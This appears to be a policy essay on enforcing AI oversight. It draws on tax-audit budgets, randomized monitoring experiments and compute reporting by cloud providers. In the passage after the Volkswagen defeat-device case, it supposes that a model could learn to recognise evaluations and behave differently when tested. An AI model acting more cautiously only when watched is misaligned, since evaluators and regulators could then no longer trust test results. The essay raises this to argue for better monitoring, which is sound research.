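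The EU's AI Office is better placed than outside researchers to measure how training compute is distributed across models near the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers have to notify it only about models that reach the threshold, so by default it doesn't learn about those just below. But under the guidelines, most models that can generate text count as general-purpose from 10^23 FLOP, and the European Commission can ask their developers for technical documents that include the compute they used. The office could request that figure for every model between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and plot the distribution. The main gap would be open-source models below the threshold, whose developers may be exempt from keeping those documents.

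## Enforcement budgets and outmatched agencies

A regulator needs staff to collect compute figures, check them against a cloud provider's records and argue about them with a developer's lawyers. Tax agencies need similar skills, and researchers have studied what happens when those agencies' budgets rise and fall. Larger budgets help the agencies collect more tax from rich people and large companies, but it is less certain whether they make those taxpayers comply. The largest companies can also afford to contest the audit itself as well as its result.

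### What a dollar of auditing brings in

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) combined the IRS's internal cost accounts with its records of individual audits for the tax years 2010 to 2014. On average, a dollar spent on auditing raised $2.17 directly. Audits of high earners cost more, but the extra tax they raised more than covered the added cost. A dollar spent auditing people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income raised about $3.20.

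Most of the revenue from an audit comes later, because people pay more tax in the years after one. The researchers measured this effect using audits that the IRS had assigned at random, since people it selects as suspicious might have changed their behaviour anyway. The later revenue was at least three times the initial amount. Counting both, an extra dollar spent auditing the top 10 percent of earners yielded more than $12, compared with $5 for the bottom half.

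The IRS cut its audits by 40 percent between tax years 2010 and 2014. Boning and colleagues found that the marginal audits had better returns than the average one, even though an agency would ideally keep its losses small by cutting its least productive audits. The marginal audits raised about as much money and cost less because of economies of scale.

These figures are weaker evidence of compliance among the wealthiest taxpayers. The deterrence estimate relies on random audits, which missed almost all the offshore accounts that Guyton and colleagues could check. An audited taxpayer may report more business income afterward but keep hiding an offshore account. However, the estimate covers only audited taxpayers, not others who become more careful after hearing about an audit.

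*How do IRS Resources Affect the Corporate Audit Process?* (Nessa, Schwab and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on large companies, using confidential audit data on listed firms. When the IRS had more resources, it proposed extra tax more often and in larger amounts. It also kept a smaller share of the extra tax it proposed, perhaps because it also pursued weaker claims.

According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *IRS Budget Cuts Cost $34 Billion in Lost US Tax Revenue* (2019), researchers calculated that another $13.7 billion in IRS funding would have brought in $34.3 billion from large listed companies, or $2.50 per dollar. Erin Towery, one of the researchers, told CBS News in *IRS budgets cuts costing the feds billions of dollars* that the lost revenue came mostly from auditing fewer returns. This estimate is weaker evidence than a random audit would provide, because budgets change at the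 same time as tax law and the economy.

Audits may also get worse when agencies are short of staff. As enforcement funding fell, a growing share of big-business audits ended with no change in the tax due, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Too Many IRS Audits of Big Businesses Result In No Change*. The IRS surveyed its staff about the cause and got many theories but no definitive answer. Towery and other outside experts blamed the cuts. The rate alone can't show whether audits got worse, because a "no change" result can mean either that the company complied or that the auditors missed something.

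### The IRS's brief expansion

In 2022 Congress gave the IRS about $80 billion over ten years on top of its normal budget, including about $46 billion for enforcement. Congress soon began taking the money back. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Doubling down on cuts to the IRS is bad* criticised a 2024 budget deal that brought forward a $10 billion cut to the enforcement money. By March 2025, Congress had cancelled about $42 billion in all. The IRS spent the last of the extra enforcement money in December 2025.

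A report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, which Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) summarises, shows how quickly the expansion came and went:

| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Audits started of people with income above $400,000 | about 35,000 | about 58,000 | about 43,000 |
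| Audits started of partnerships | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |

By January 2026 the staff had shrunk to 17,517, over a third below the 2024 figure. The inspector general expects the full effects to appear later, since an audit can take years to close. Total enforcement revenue fell by only 5 percent in 2025, but 87 percent of it came from collecting tax that the IRS already knew people owed rather than from finding unreported income.

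IRS audits of partnerships fell by two-thirds in 2024, when the agency was hiring fastest. The inspector general attributes the decline to a reorganisation, staff moves and training delays, followed by the 2025 job cuts. Partnerships are among the hardest places to find tax evasion by rich people, so the expansion ended before it had produced many of the most needed audits.

The IRS's *Compliance presence* gives a tax year 2021 audit rate of 6.6 percent for people with income of $10 million or more, 3.9 percent for $5 million to $10 million, and 0.9 percent for $1 million to $5 million. These are the latest complete figures because the IRS generally has three years to audit a return. The rates for 2025 incomes, which will reflect the staff cuts, won't be final until 2029.

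The largest companies have had no such reprieve. Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026) reports that the IRS closed 281 audits of companies with at least $20 billion in assets in 2025, up from 250 the year before. There are nearly 600 such corporate groups, but one group can account for several audits, so these figures don't show that the IRS audits half of them each year. The audits produced $8.6 billion in recommended extra tax. Companies disputed about $7.4 billion of it in just 55 cases, so they usually fight when a lot of money is involved.

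### Microsoft and its auditors

In 2007, the IRS began auditing the prices Microsoft had charged its foreign and Puerto Rican subsidiaries for rights to its software, starting with tax year 2004. The Puerto Rican operation ran a small plant that copied software onto discs. As in the earlier example of the software group, the rights had no market price.

In 2014 the IRS hired a private law firm, Quinn Emanuel, for about $2.2 million to help with its audit of Microsoft. Its lawyers charged more than $1,000 an hour, far more than any government lawyer earns. The Treasury then issued a temporary rule that let outside contractors question witnesses. Microsoft argued that the IRS had improperly handed part of the audit to private litigators, and it resisted the agency's summonses for documents and testimony.

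The government went to court in December 2014. Almost a year later, a federal judge in Seattle ordered Microsoft to comply, although he was troubled by how involved the law firm had become. The two sides then argued over which documents were confidential legal or tax advice, and in January 2020 the judge ordered Microsoft to hand over most of them.

By then, Congress had passed the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which bars IRS contractors from questioning witnesses under oath and restricts the special type of summons used against Microsoft. That type of summons stops the deadline for assessing tax from running out while a court considers it. Microsoft had lost in court, but the law gave companies in future audits much of the protection Microsoft had wanted.

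In September 2023 the IRS proposed charging Microsoft an extra $28.9 billion in tax for 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest. That is more than twice the agency's normal annual budget of $12.3 billion. Microsoft disputes the whole claim and says that tax it has since paid under a 2017 law could reduce the amount by up to $10 billion. It took the case to the IRS's internal appeals office and could go to court if the appeal fails. In its July 2025 annual report, Microsoft said it did not expect a final resolution within the next 12 months.

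No court has decided whether Microsoft owes the money, so the case doesn't prove evasion or even unlawful pricing. The IRS was also slow, and a company is entitled to challenge a summons. But the dispute had lasted 18 years by 2025, and a delay like that would matter more in AI. The government charges interest on unpaid tax, so it can eventually recover most of what it lost. If an AI developer spent five years disputing an inspector's right to see its test results, the model would be obsolete before the inspector saw them.

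An AI law can prevent some of this by stating in advance who may take part in an inspection. The EU's AI Act expressly allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A developer could still dispute the choice of expert or the scope of the request.

### The export-control bureau

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the American chip controls, is tiny compared with the IRS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) asked for 123 percent more for enforcement than in 2024, and 59 percent more overall. It reported that each enforcement agent was handling 26 cases and another 19 leads on average, far more than at comparable agencies. Congress granted part of the increase, and the bureau came back with a larger request for 2027:

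| | 2024 budget | 2026 request | 2026 budget | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $191 million | $303 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement | $86 million | $192 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement posts | 247 | 473 | 299 | 669 |

The 2027 request would give the bureau 1,077 posts in total, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The number of enforcement officials abroad would rise from 25 to 65. Some of the money is unrelated to chips, including $20 million for tariff investigations.

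The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* provides the full $450 million, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* provides $414.2 million, but neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that a senator on the appropriations committee expects another stopgap until February or March. Stopgaps normally hold agencies at existing funding levels, so unless Congress makes an exception, the bureau will have to wait for its increase even though both committees support it.

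Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Recent totals seem to support him. Kessler, the bureau's head, testified in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, nearly four times the 2024 enforcement budget.

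But those totals depend on a few large settlements and are a poor measure of success. The three that Kessler singled out, worth $383 million together, involved chip-making equipment, chip-design software and automotive technology, and none was for smuggling AI chips. Tax that arrives late is still useful to the government, but a fine can't bring back a chip that has already reached a Chinese laboratory. When the bureau prevents a shipment, it collects no fine. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that the government has slowed its training and outreach for exporters, which help honest companies avoid mistakes.

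Kessler also cited the Supermicro case, an indictment over a "multi-billion dollar" scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. If that means at least $2 billion, the alleged scheme was worth more than eight times the bureau's 2026 budget. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion in capital spending this year, most of it for AI, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the bureau's annual budget about every three hours.

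Even if Congress approves the money, the bureau may struggle to use it well. It would have to more than double its enforcement posts, and the IRS's experience with partnerships suggests that training could disrupt the most difficult work for a year or more. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the bureau's funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and recommended that the Commerce Department start long-term workforce planning. The bureau's workload is also growing because it must now enforce its new rule on remote use of chips abroad, which the law firm Wiley covers in its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

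### The EU AI Office and the states

The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. Most of them do work other than inspecting models, such as funding research, promoting the use of AI and coordinating national regulators. A specialist unit handles AI safety. The Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help in assessing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. It can also consult a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts.

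The team is small for the duties it enforces, although it has only a few dozen models to examine. It also depends on contractors, which could create conflicts of interest if the same firms want work from developers.

American states have fewer enforcement resources. New York's new oversight office will have to build expertise while it processes its first registrations, although developers' payments towards its costs give it dedicated funding. California's SB 53 creates no equivalent office. The attorney general enforces the law alongside consumer, environmental and criminal laws, and a separate emergency-management agency receives the incident reports.

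### Beyond the size of the budget

Comparisons between a regulator's budget and an industry's spending prove little, because most of the $740 billion goes on buildings, chips and power, and a regulator doesn't need to match that to check a training run. The number of firms it has to oversee matters more. The Commerce Department requested about $152 million for 313 new enforcement and support posts, or nearly $500,000 each. At that cost, a regulator could assign 20 specialists to each of ten frontier developers for about $100 million a year. That is less than BIS already spends on enforcement, but BIS has to watch exporters, resellers and shipping agents worldwide.

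Good information can also replace a lot of staff. The IRS's automated programme for matching tax returns with third-party reports closed 987,460 cases in 2025, about twice as many as its auditors did. The programme's revenue fell only slightly between 2023 and 2025, from $4 billion to $3.9 billion, while audit revenue rose and then fell by 35 percent. With routine reports from cloud providers, an AI regulator might need only a few analysts to detect an undeclared training run, whereas finding one by inspection would take many more people and some luck.

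An agency's workload also depends on who has to prove the case. In American tax disputes, the taxpayer generally has to show that the IRS's assessment is wrong. A prosecutor in a smuggling case must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly broke the law, which takes far more work per case. The AI Act splits the burden. A developer above the compute threshold has to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission has to show that a developer's safety measures were inadequate before fining the developer. Licensing takes less work to enforce in this respect, because applicants have to make a convincing case to get a licence.

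Extra posts help little if the agency can't fill them with people who understand the technology. Most American civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, and a frontier laboratory may pay an experienced researcher several times that. Some people will accept lower pay for public service, at least for a few years, but they may later work for the companies they inspected. An agency can avoid the salary limit by hiring contractors, as the IRS did with Quinn Emanuel, but the company under investigation can then challenge their use.

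An agency can't plan on money that politicians may take back. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for BIS, more than a tenth of its budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. By June the administration was requesting the largest increase in the bureau's history. The IRS was promised extra enforcement money for ten years but ran out of it in just over three. AI companies and investors, who already spend heavily on elections, could lobby for a smaller enforcement budget without opposing a popular safety law.

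A regulator that charges the companies it oversees, as New York's does, depends less on annual budget votes. The EU's Digital Services Act also lets the Commission charge the largest online platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income for the cost of supervising them. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee. In September 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act, and gave the Commission up to a year to correct the mistake.

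## Experiments on how monitoring is designed

The quality of the information a regulator pays for depends on who collects it and whether the regulated firm can anticipate the check. Economists have compared several monitoring arrangements, sometimes by assigning them at random. None of these studies involved AI developers, and some of the results apply to them better than others.

### Danish taxpayers

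*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both groups.

The auditors found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but a lot on income that people reported themselves. Past audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither affected third-party reported income, presumably because there was little evasion to deter.

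The audits and letters were assigned at random, but the type of income people earned was not. Business profits may be easier to hide than wages for other reasons, such as payment in cash. Random audits in Denmark also missed offshore accounts, as the leaked HSBC files showed.

The Danish audits and letters made a difference only where no third party was reporting. Cloud providers could report a developer's compute, much as employers report wages, but no outside party routinely records the results of the developer's safety tests. A regulator with good cloud records could therefore spend most of its inspectors' time on those tests.

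### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to submit yearly pollution audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could serve the same factory for at most three years running, and risked losing their certification over a false report. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

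Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, over two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
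- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The colleges also took readings at factories still under the old system, where the auditors didn't know that anyone would check their readings. There, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance, and many of the false figures were just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues.

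Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 80 percent less common. The factories also cut their pollution. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm's work under the two systems gave much the same result, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from better auditors. This suggests that hiring reputable firms would not solve the problem.

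The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win an auditor business even with re-checks. Random assignment wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher pay and a bribe as well.

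The re-checks would be the hard part to copy for AI. Two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but evaluators looking for dangerous abilities in a model could honestly disagree, because they may choose different tests or put in different amounts of effort. Re-checks would work better for narrower questions, such as how much compute a run used, who could copy the model's weights, or whether the model refuses a fixed set of requests. The factories were also small, with under about $2 million in capital investment each, and a frontier developer has far more to offer an auditor.

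### Shell companies by email

Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether firms that sell shell companies check who is buying. International standards require that authorities be able to trace a company to its real owner, so in practice the seller has to ask for identification. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to buy a company with some privacy. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 sellers in 182 countries, asking about the price and the documents required.

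Of the sellers who replied, 48 percent didn't ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none. Sellers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries. Sellers in the United States, which doesn't license them, did especially badly, and more than 40 percent of those who replied asked for no identification. Several countries that do regulate sellers had near-perfect records.

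The researchers randomly varied the emails. Some quoted the international rule and some also mentioned penalties, but neither made sellers more likely to ask for certified documents. In the international sample, offering to pay extra for confidentiality cut the share of emails that led to such a request from 18.9 to 14.2 percent. The share that led to an offer requiring no identification also fell, from 8.7 to 6 percent, so offering more money made sellers less careful about documents but didn't make fully anonymous companies easier to get.

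Things were no better ten years later, even though governments had tightened their rules considerably. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round of over 5,400 emails, 10 percent of which produced an offer that required no identification. A buyer had to approach about 10 sellers to get one such offer, compared with 11 in the first round, though the difference is too small to mean much and the two rounds covered different sellers. A related experiment found that banks also continued to accept customers who posed a high risk of financial crime, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021).

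Public registers of beneficial owners were a popular reform that decade, but the experiment couldn't measure any benefit from them because it counted only requests for documents. At the time, Britain didn't verify what people entered in its register, which listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain has since let its registrar reject entries and begun to require identity checks. New York now requires AI developers to list their larger owners, and the reliability of that list will also depend on how well the state checks it.

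A seller who doesn't ask for identification by email might ask for a passport later. A cloud provider that rents out thousands of chips also deals with its customer for months and has more to lose than someone selling a $500 company. I would therefore apply these results more readily to small chip resellers than to large cloud companies. An export-control agency could easily use the same method by sending invented customers to resellers and cloud firms and counting how many ask who they are. This would give it a failure rate that doesn't depend on the cases it catches.

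### Tests that firms can see coming

Under the US Clean Air Act, many sites measure particulate pollution only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to examine pollution on the other five days.

The air was 1.6 percent cleaner on monitored days. When a county had recently come close to the legal limit, the gap rose to over 7 percent. The gap disappeared when a monitoring site closed, and sites that measured every day had none. Nothing else in the economy is likely to follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the best explanation. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, since they were 10 percent more likely on monitored days to ask residents to cut pollution.

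Daily measurement would close the gap but cost roughly $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000. Random dates would be cheaper, but the EPA chose a fixed calendar to avoid the administrative burden of a random one. That burden would be small for a regulator with a dozen AI developers to visit. The average effect in Zou is modest, but advance notice would probably help a developer more, because it can change a model's settings in minutes, while a county can't easily switch off its factories for a day.

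Regulators measured new cars' exhaust in a laboratory, running each car through a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected these tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time and the air pressure. During a test, the car ran its full emission controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

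Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Unannounced laboratory tests wouldn't have caught it. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year and confessed only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next models.

An AI developer could do something similar by giving evaluators a more cautious version of a model than customers get. Unlike a car, a model may also learn to recognise tests without the developer intending it. In either case, the evaluator needs evidence from ordinary use, such as a random sample of what the deployed model did last month. That is more intrusive than a road test, because the records contain customers' private information.

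### Air monitors in China

Chinese city leaders' careers depend partly on air quality, and their own staff could influence the pollution readings until the central government automated the monitoring stations. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after the switch, which happened on different days in different cities. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of particles in the air, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed there.

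The American Economic Association notes that the estimates were positive in more than 70 percent of cities, so a few bad cities don't explain the result. An earlier version by Greenstone and colleagues found that poorer and more polluted cities had under-reported more. If the new instruments simply read higher than the old ones, the jump should have been similar everywhere. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2024) found that real-time monitors also led to more enforcement against local polluters, targeted it better and reduced pollution.

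Officials kept cheating after monitoring was automated. They sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an some stuffed cotton or gauze into them. So in 2016 the environment ministry took the stations from the cities and handed nearly 1,500 of them to six private firms, which it selected and paid itself. It spread each firm's stations over several provinces, partly to prevent cosy relationships with local officials.

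The cities found a way around this by giving their monitoring firms other work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) examined city contracts unrelated to running the stations. After the reform, the chance that a city had given such a contract to its own monitoring firm rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After a contract, the firm's stations reported cleaner air, but satellite data showed no change. Cities also took less action against polluters near the stations. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that in these cities the contracts cancelled 65 to 130 percent of any improvement from the reform.

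Cities chose when to award the contracts, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. But it shows a gap in the Gujarat design, which controlled only the auditor's fee. An accounting or security firm that audits an AI developer may also hope to sell it consulting or get its models at a discount. The obvious remedy is a ban on other business between the two during the audit and for some years afterwards. The researchers suggest that the ministry may have avoided such a ban for fear that firms wouldn't bid. An AI regulator would have the same worry, because few firms can evaluate frontier models.

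Italy's experience is more encouraging. Mayors used to appoint the auditors of their towns' accounts, but since 2011 the auditors have been chosen at random. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that budget surpluses and debt repayments improved, mostly because towns raised more tax. The improvement was largest where mayors had been most likely to capture their auditors. It was also larger where the auditors had more expertise, so independence may be worth less if the chosen auditor doesn't understand the accounts. A lottery for AI auditors would need to draw only from qualified people.

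### Banks that estimated their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses don't fall on depositors or taxpayers. Since 2007, international rules have let banks set the amount partly by using their own models to estimate the chance that each borrower will default. A lower estimate lets a bank use less capital, which raises returns for shareholders. Supervisors must approve every model first.

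In Germany, 45 of the 1,603 banks studied adopted this approach, including the largest. Supervisors approved their models one portfolio at a time, so for some years a bank's estimates determined how much capital it had to hold for some of its loans but not for others. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used this to compare estimates for the same borrower in the same year.

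Banks' risk estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when those estimates determined how much capital the banks had to hold. Yet the banks charged those borrowers similar or higher interest, which suggests they knew about the risk they weren't reporting. The gap was widest at banks short of capital. In a 2021 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

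The banks apparently didn't falsify anything. Their estimates for existing loans stayed the same when the new rules began to apply to those loans, and the worst underestimates were for loans they made after the reform. This happened even though the models had been approved in advance. Behn and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

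Frontier AI developers are in a similar position when they decide which of their own tests determine whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. They could understate the risk without lying, for instance by choosing tests they expect the model to pass. Bank supervisors could compare banks' estimates with actual defaults a year or two later, but AI regulators may never be able to make a similar comparison because the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened.

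Interest rates were useful because the banks had a commercial reason to get them right. An AI regulator could look for information that developers have a similar reason to get right. For example, if a developer tells the regulator that a model is no use to hackers but advertises the model's hacking ability to security companies, the advertisement is probably closer to the truth.

### The auditors in current AI rules

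These studies give some support to four features of a monitoring system. The table shows which of them the main AI regimes have.

| Feature | White House Accord | California and New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns and pays the auditor | No; each company hires its own | No outside audit required | Only when the Commission appoints its own experts |
| Random re-checks | None | None | The Commission can test models, but not on a random schedule |
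| Continuous measurement | By the company itself | No; periodic publications and incident reports | By the developer itself |
| Data from parties with no stake | None | None | None required; developers report their own compute |

Under the accord, each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as companies in Gujarat did before the experiment. The accord's terms are worse in one respect, because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, whereas Gujarat's regulator received every audit report. AI companies can afford a proper audit, so their auditors have less reason to skip the work altogether, but an auditor that reports bad news can still lose the client.

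California requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any, and New York's rules closely follow California's. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks for independent outside evaluators in many cases, but the developer picks them. The Commission's power to test a model itself is the closest thing to a re-check under any of these rules. It can do so when a developer's documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. A developer whose documents look adequate may therefore never be tested.

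The federal government's voluntary review of frontier models is harder to judge because outsiders can't tell, without seeing its framework, who does the testing or whether anyone checks the results. In a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked President Trump to release the framework.

The six companies in the accord could adopt most of the Gujarat design without a new law. They could pay into a common fund, let an outside body assign the auditors, and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests. The second team should sample individual tests rather than whole companies, since a fifth of six companies is only about one. If an audit contained 100 tests and the auditor had misreported ten, repeating a random 20 would uncover at least one of the ten about 90 percent of the time. If the auditor had misreported only the most important result,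 the chance of catching it would be 20 percent, so the team should always repeat the most important tests as well.

New York could require something similar. Developers there already help pay for the state's oversight office, an arrangement that resembles Gujarat's central fund, and the office's parent department can write further rules. It is unclear whether the department has the authority to make audits compulsory.

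Data from parties with no stake may be hard to find. Cloud providers have the best records of who trains what, but Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A regulator would have to check a cloud provider's figures too, for example against the number of chips the manufacturer delivered and the electricity the data centre used.

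## How computing power differs from hidden income

Most of the tax evidence concerns money, which a banker can move abroad within hours. AI chips are physical objects that fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes compute easier to govern than data, algorithms and talent, the other ingredients of AI. They name four properties: compute is detectable, excludable (whoever holds it can stop others using it) and quantifiable, and a few companies dominate its supply chain. If all four hold, escaping oversight will be harder in AI than the tax evidence suggests.

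### The four properties

An Nvidia system with eight H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts. The 30,000 chips that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months would therefore draw about 38 megawatts before cooling, as much as some 30,000 American homes. A site that size needs permits and a large grid connection, and satellite images usually show it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre.

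Smaller runs are harder to spot. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would need only 3,000 chips and about 4 megawatts over the same period, which many ordinary data centres could supply. Spreading training across several sites may also make physical detection harder. Even at a known site, an inspector can't tell from electricity use alone whether the chips are training a model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often an inspector relying on power data would raise a false alarm.

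Compute is excludable because the owner of a chip can disconnect a customer, and two customers can't use the same capacity at once. Access to algorithms is harder to restrict. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. But only the holder of a chip can cut off a user's access, so excludability no longer helps oversight once the chip belongs to someone who won't cooperate.

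Anyone can count chips and look up their speed, but regulators still don't measure training compute themselves. Ansari found that the European and American rules relied on figures that developers reported. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they would offer little protection against an owner who wanted to cheat. By one estimate Ansari cites, a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if work had started in April 2026, the meter would not be in general use before late 2031.

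The supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated than banking. Taiwan's TSMC made over 90 percent of these chips in 2023, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. However, CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If this is true, shell companies deceived TSMC much as they had deceived tax authorities. Customs records don't solve this problem, because the exporter fills in the buyer and the destination.

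Chips are clearly easier to police than bank accounts in one way, because they go out of date. A family can leave money in a hidden account for generations, but a laboratory that wants to keep up needs new chips every few years and must risk discovery each time. If each illegal shipment had an independent 10 percent chance of discovery, the authorities would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of ten.

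### Who could do the job of a bank

Danish taxpayers hid very little of the income that someone else had reported. Several companies could report on AI developers in the same way, although each sees only part of what a developer does.

| Company | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturer | How many chips it made, and for which design company | Who ends up with them |
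| Chip seller | The first buyer | Later resale, and who rents the chips |
| Cloud provider | Who pays for which chips, and for how long | What the customer rents elsewhere |
| Electricity supplier | How much power a site draws | What the power is for |

Cloud providers are the closest equivalent to banks. They already record chip-hours, power and network use for billing, and Ansari rates these records as usable for oversight now. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s takes about 70 million chip-hours, so a provider might send its first warning at 35 million.

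A warning like this is harder to interpret than a bank's report. If a bank reports €5,000 in interest, the same €5,000 should appear on the tax return. But a developer uses its chips for many things besides training, and Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Google, Nvidia and Amazon that 60 to 90 percent of AI computing goes into running finished models. Suppose a large developer has 300,000 H100s. They provide about 110 million chip-days a year, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 2.9 million, or less than 3 percent. Outsiders who saw only the total would not notice it. For a start-up with 30,000 of the same chips, the run would take up more than a quarter of the year's capacity.

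Finding an undeclared training run at a large developer would require the cloud provider to report what kind of work its chips were doing. Software can identify AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 percent accuracy, according to research that Ansari cites. But nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who try to disguise their work.

Some of the richest developers, including Google, Meta and Amazon, own their data centres and have no outside cloud provider, much like self-employed people who keep their own books. The companies that sold them chips could report the purchases. But Google also designs chips, and for those the first outsider with useful records is the manufacturer.

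### Checking who rents the chips

A cloud provider has to identify its customers before it can report on them. Executive Order 14110 required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but that duty ended when President Trump revoked the order.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) revived part of the idea. The rule makes data centres and chip exporters check whether anyone in China or certain other countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. It is a look-through rule, so a Chinese company can't avoid it just by signing through a subsidiary in Singapore.

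According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to such companies. That is about 760 H100s, which would take more than a year to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that operate as one system. Operators that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

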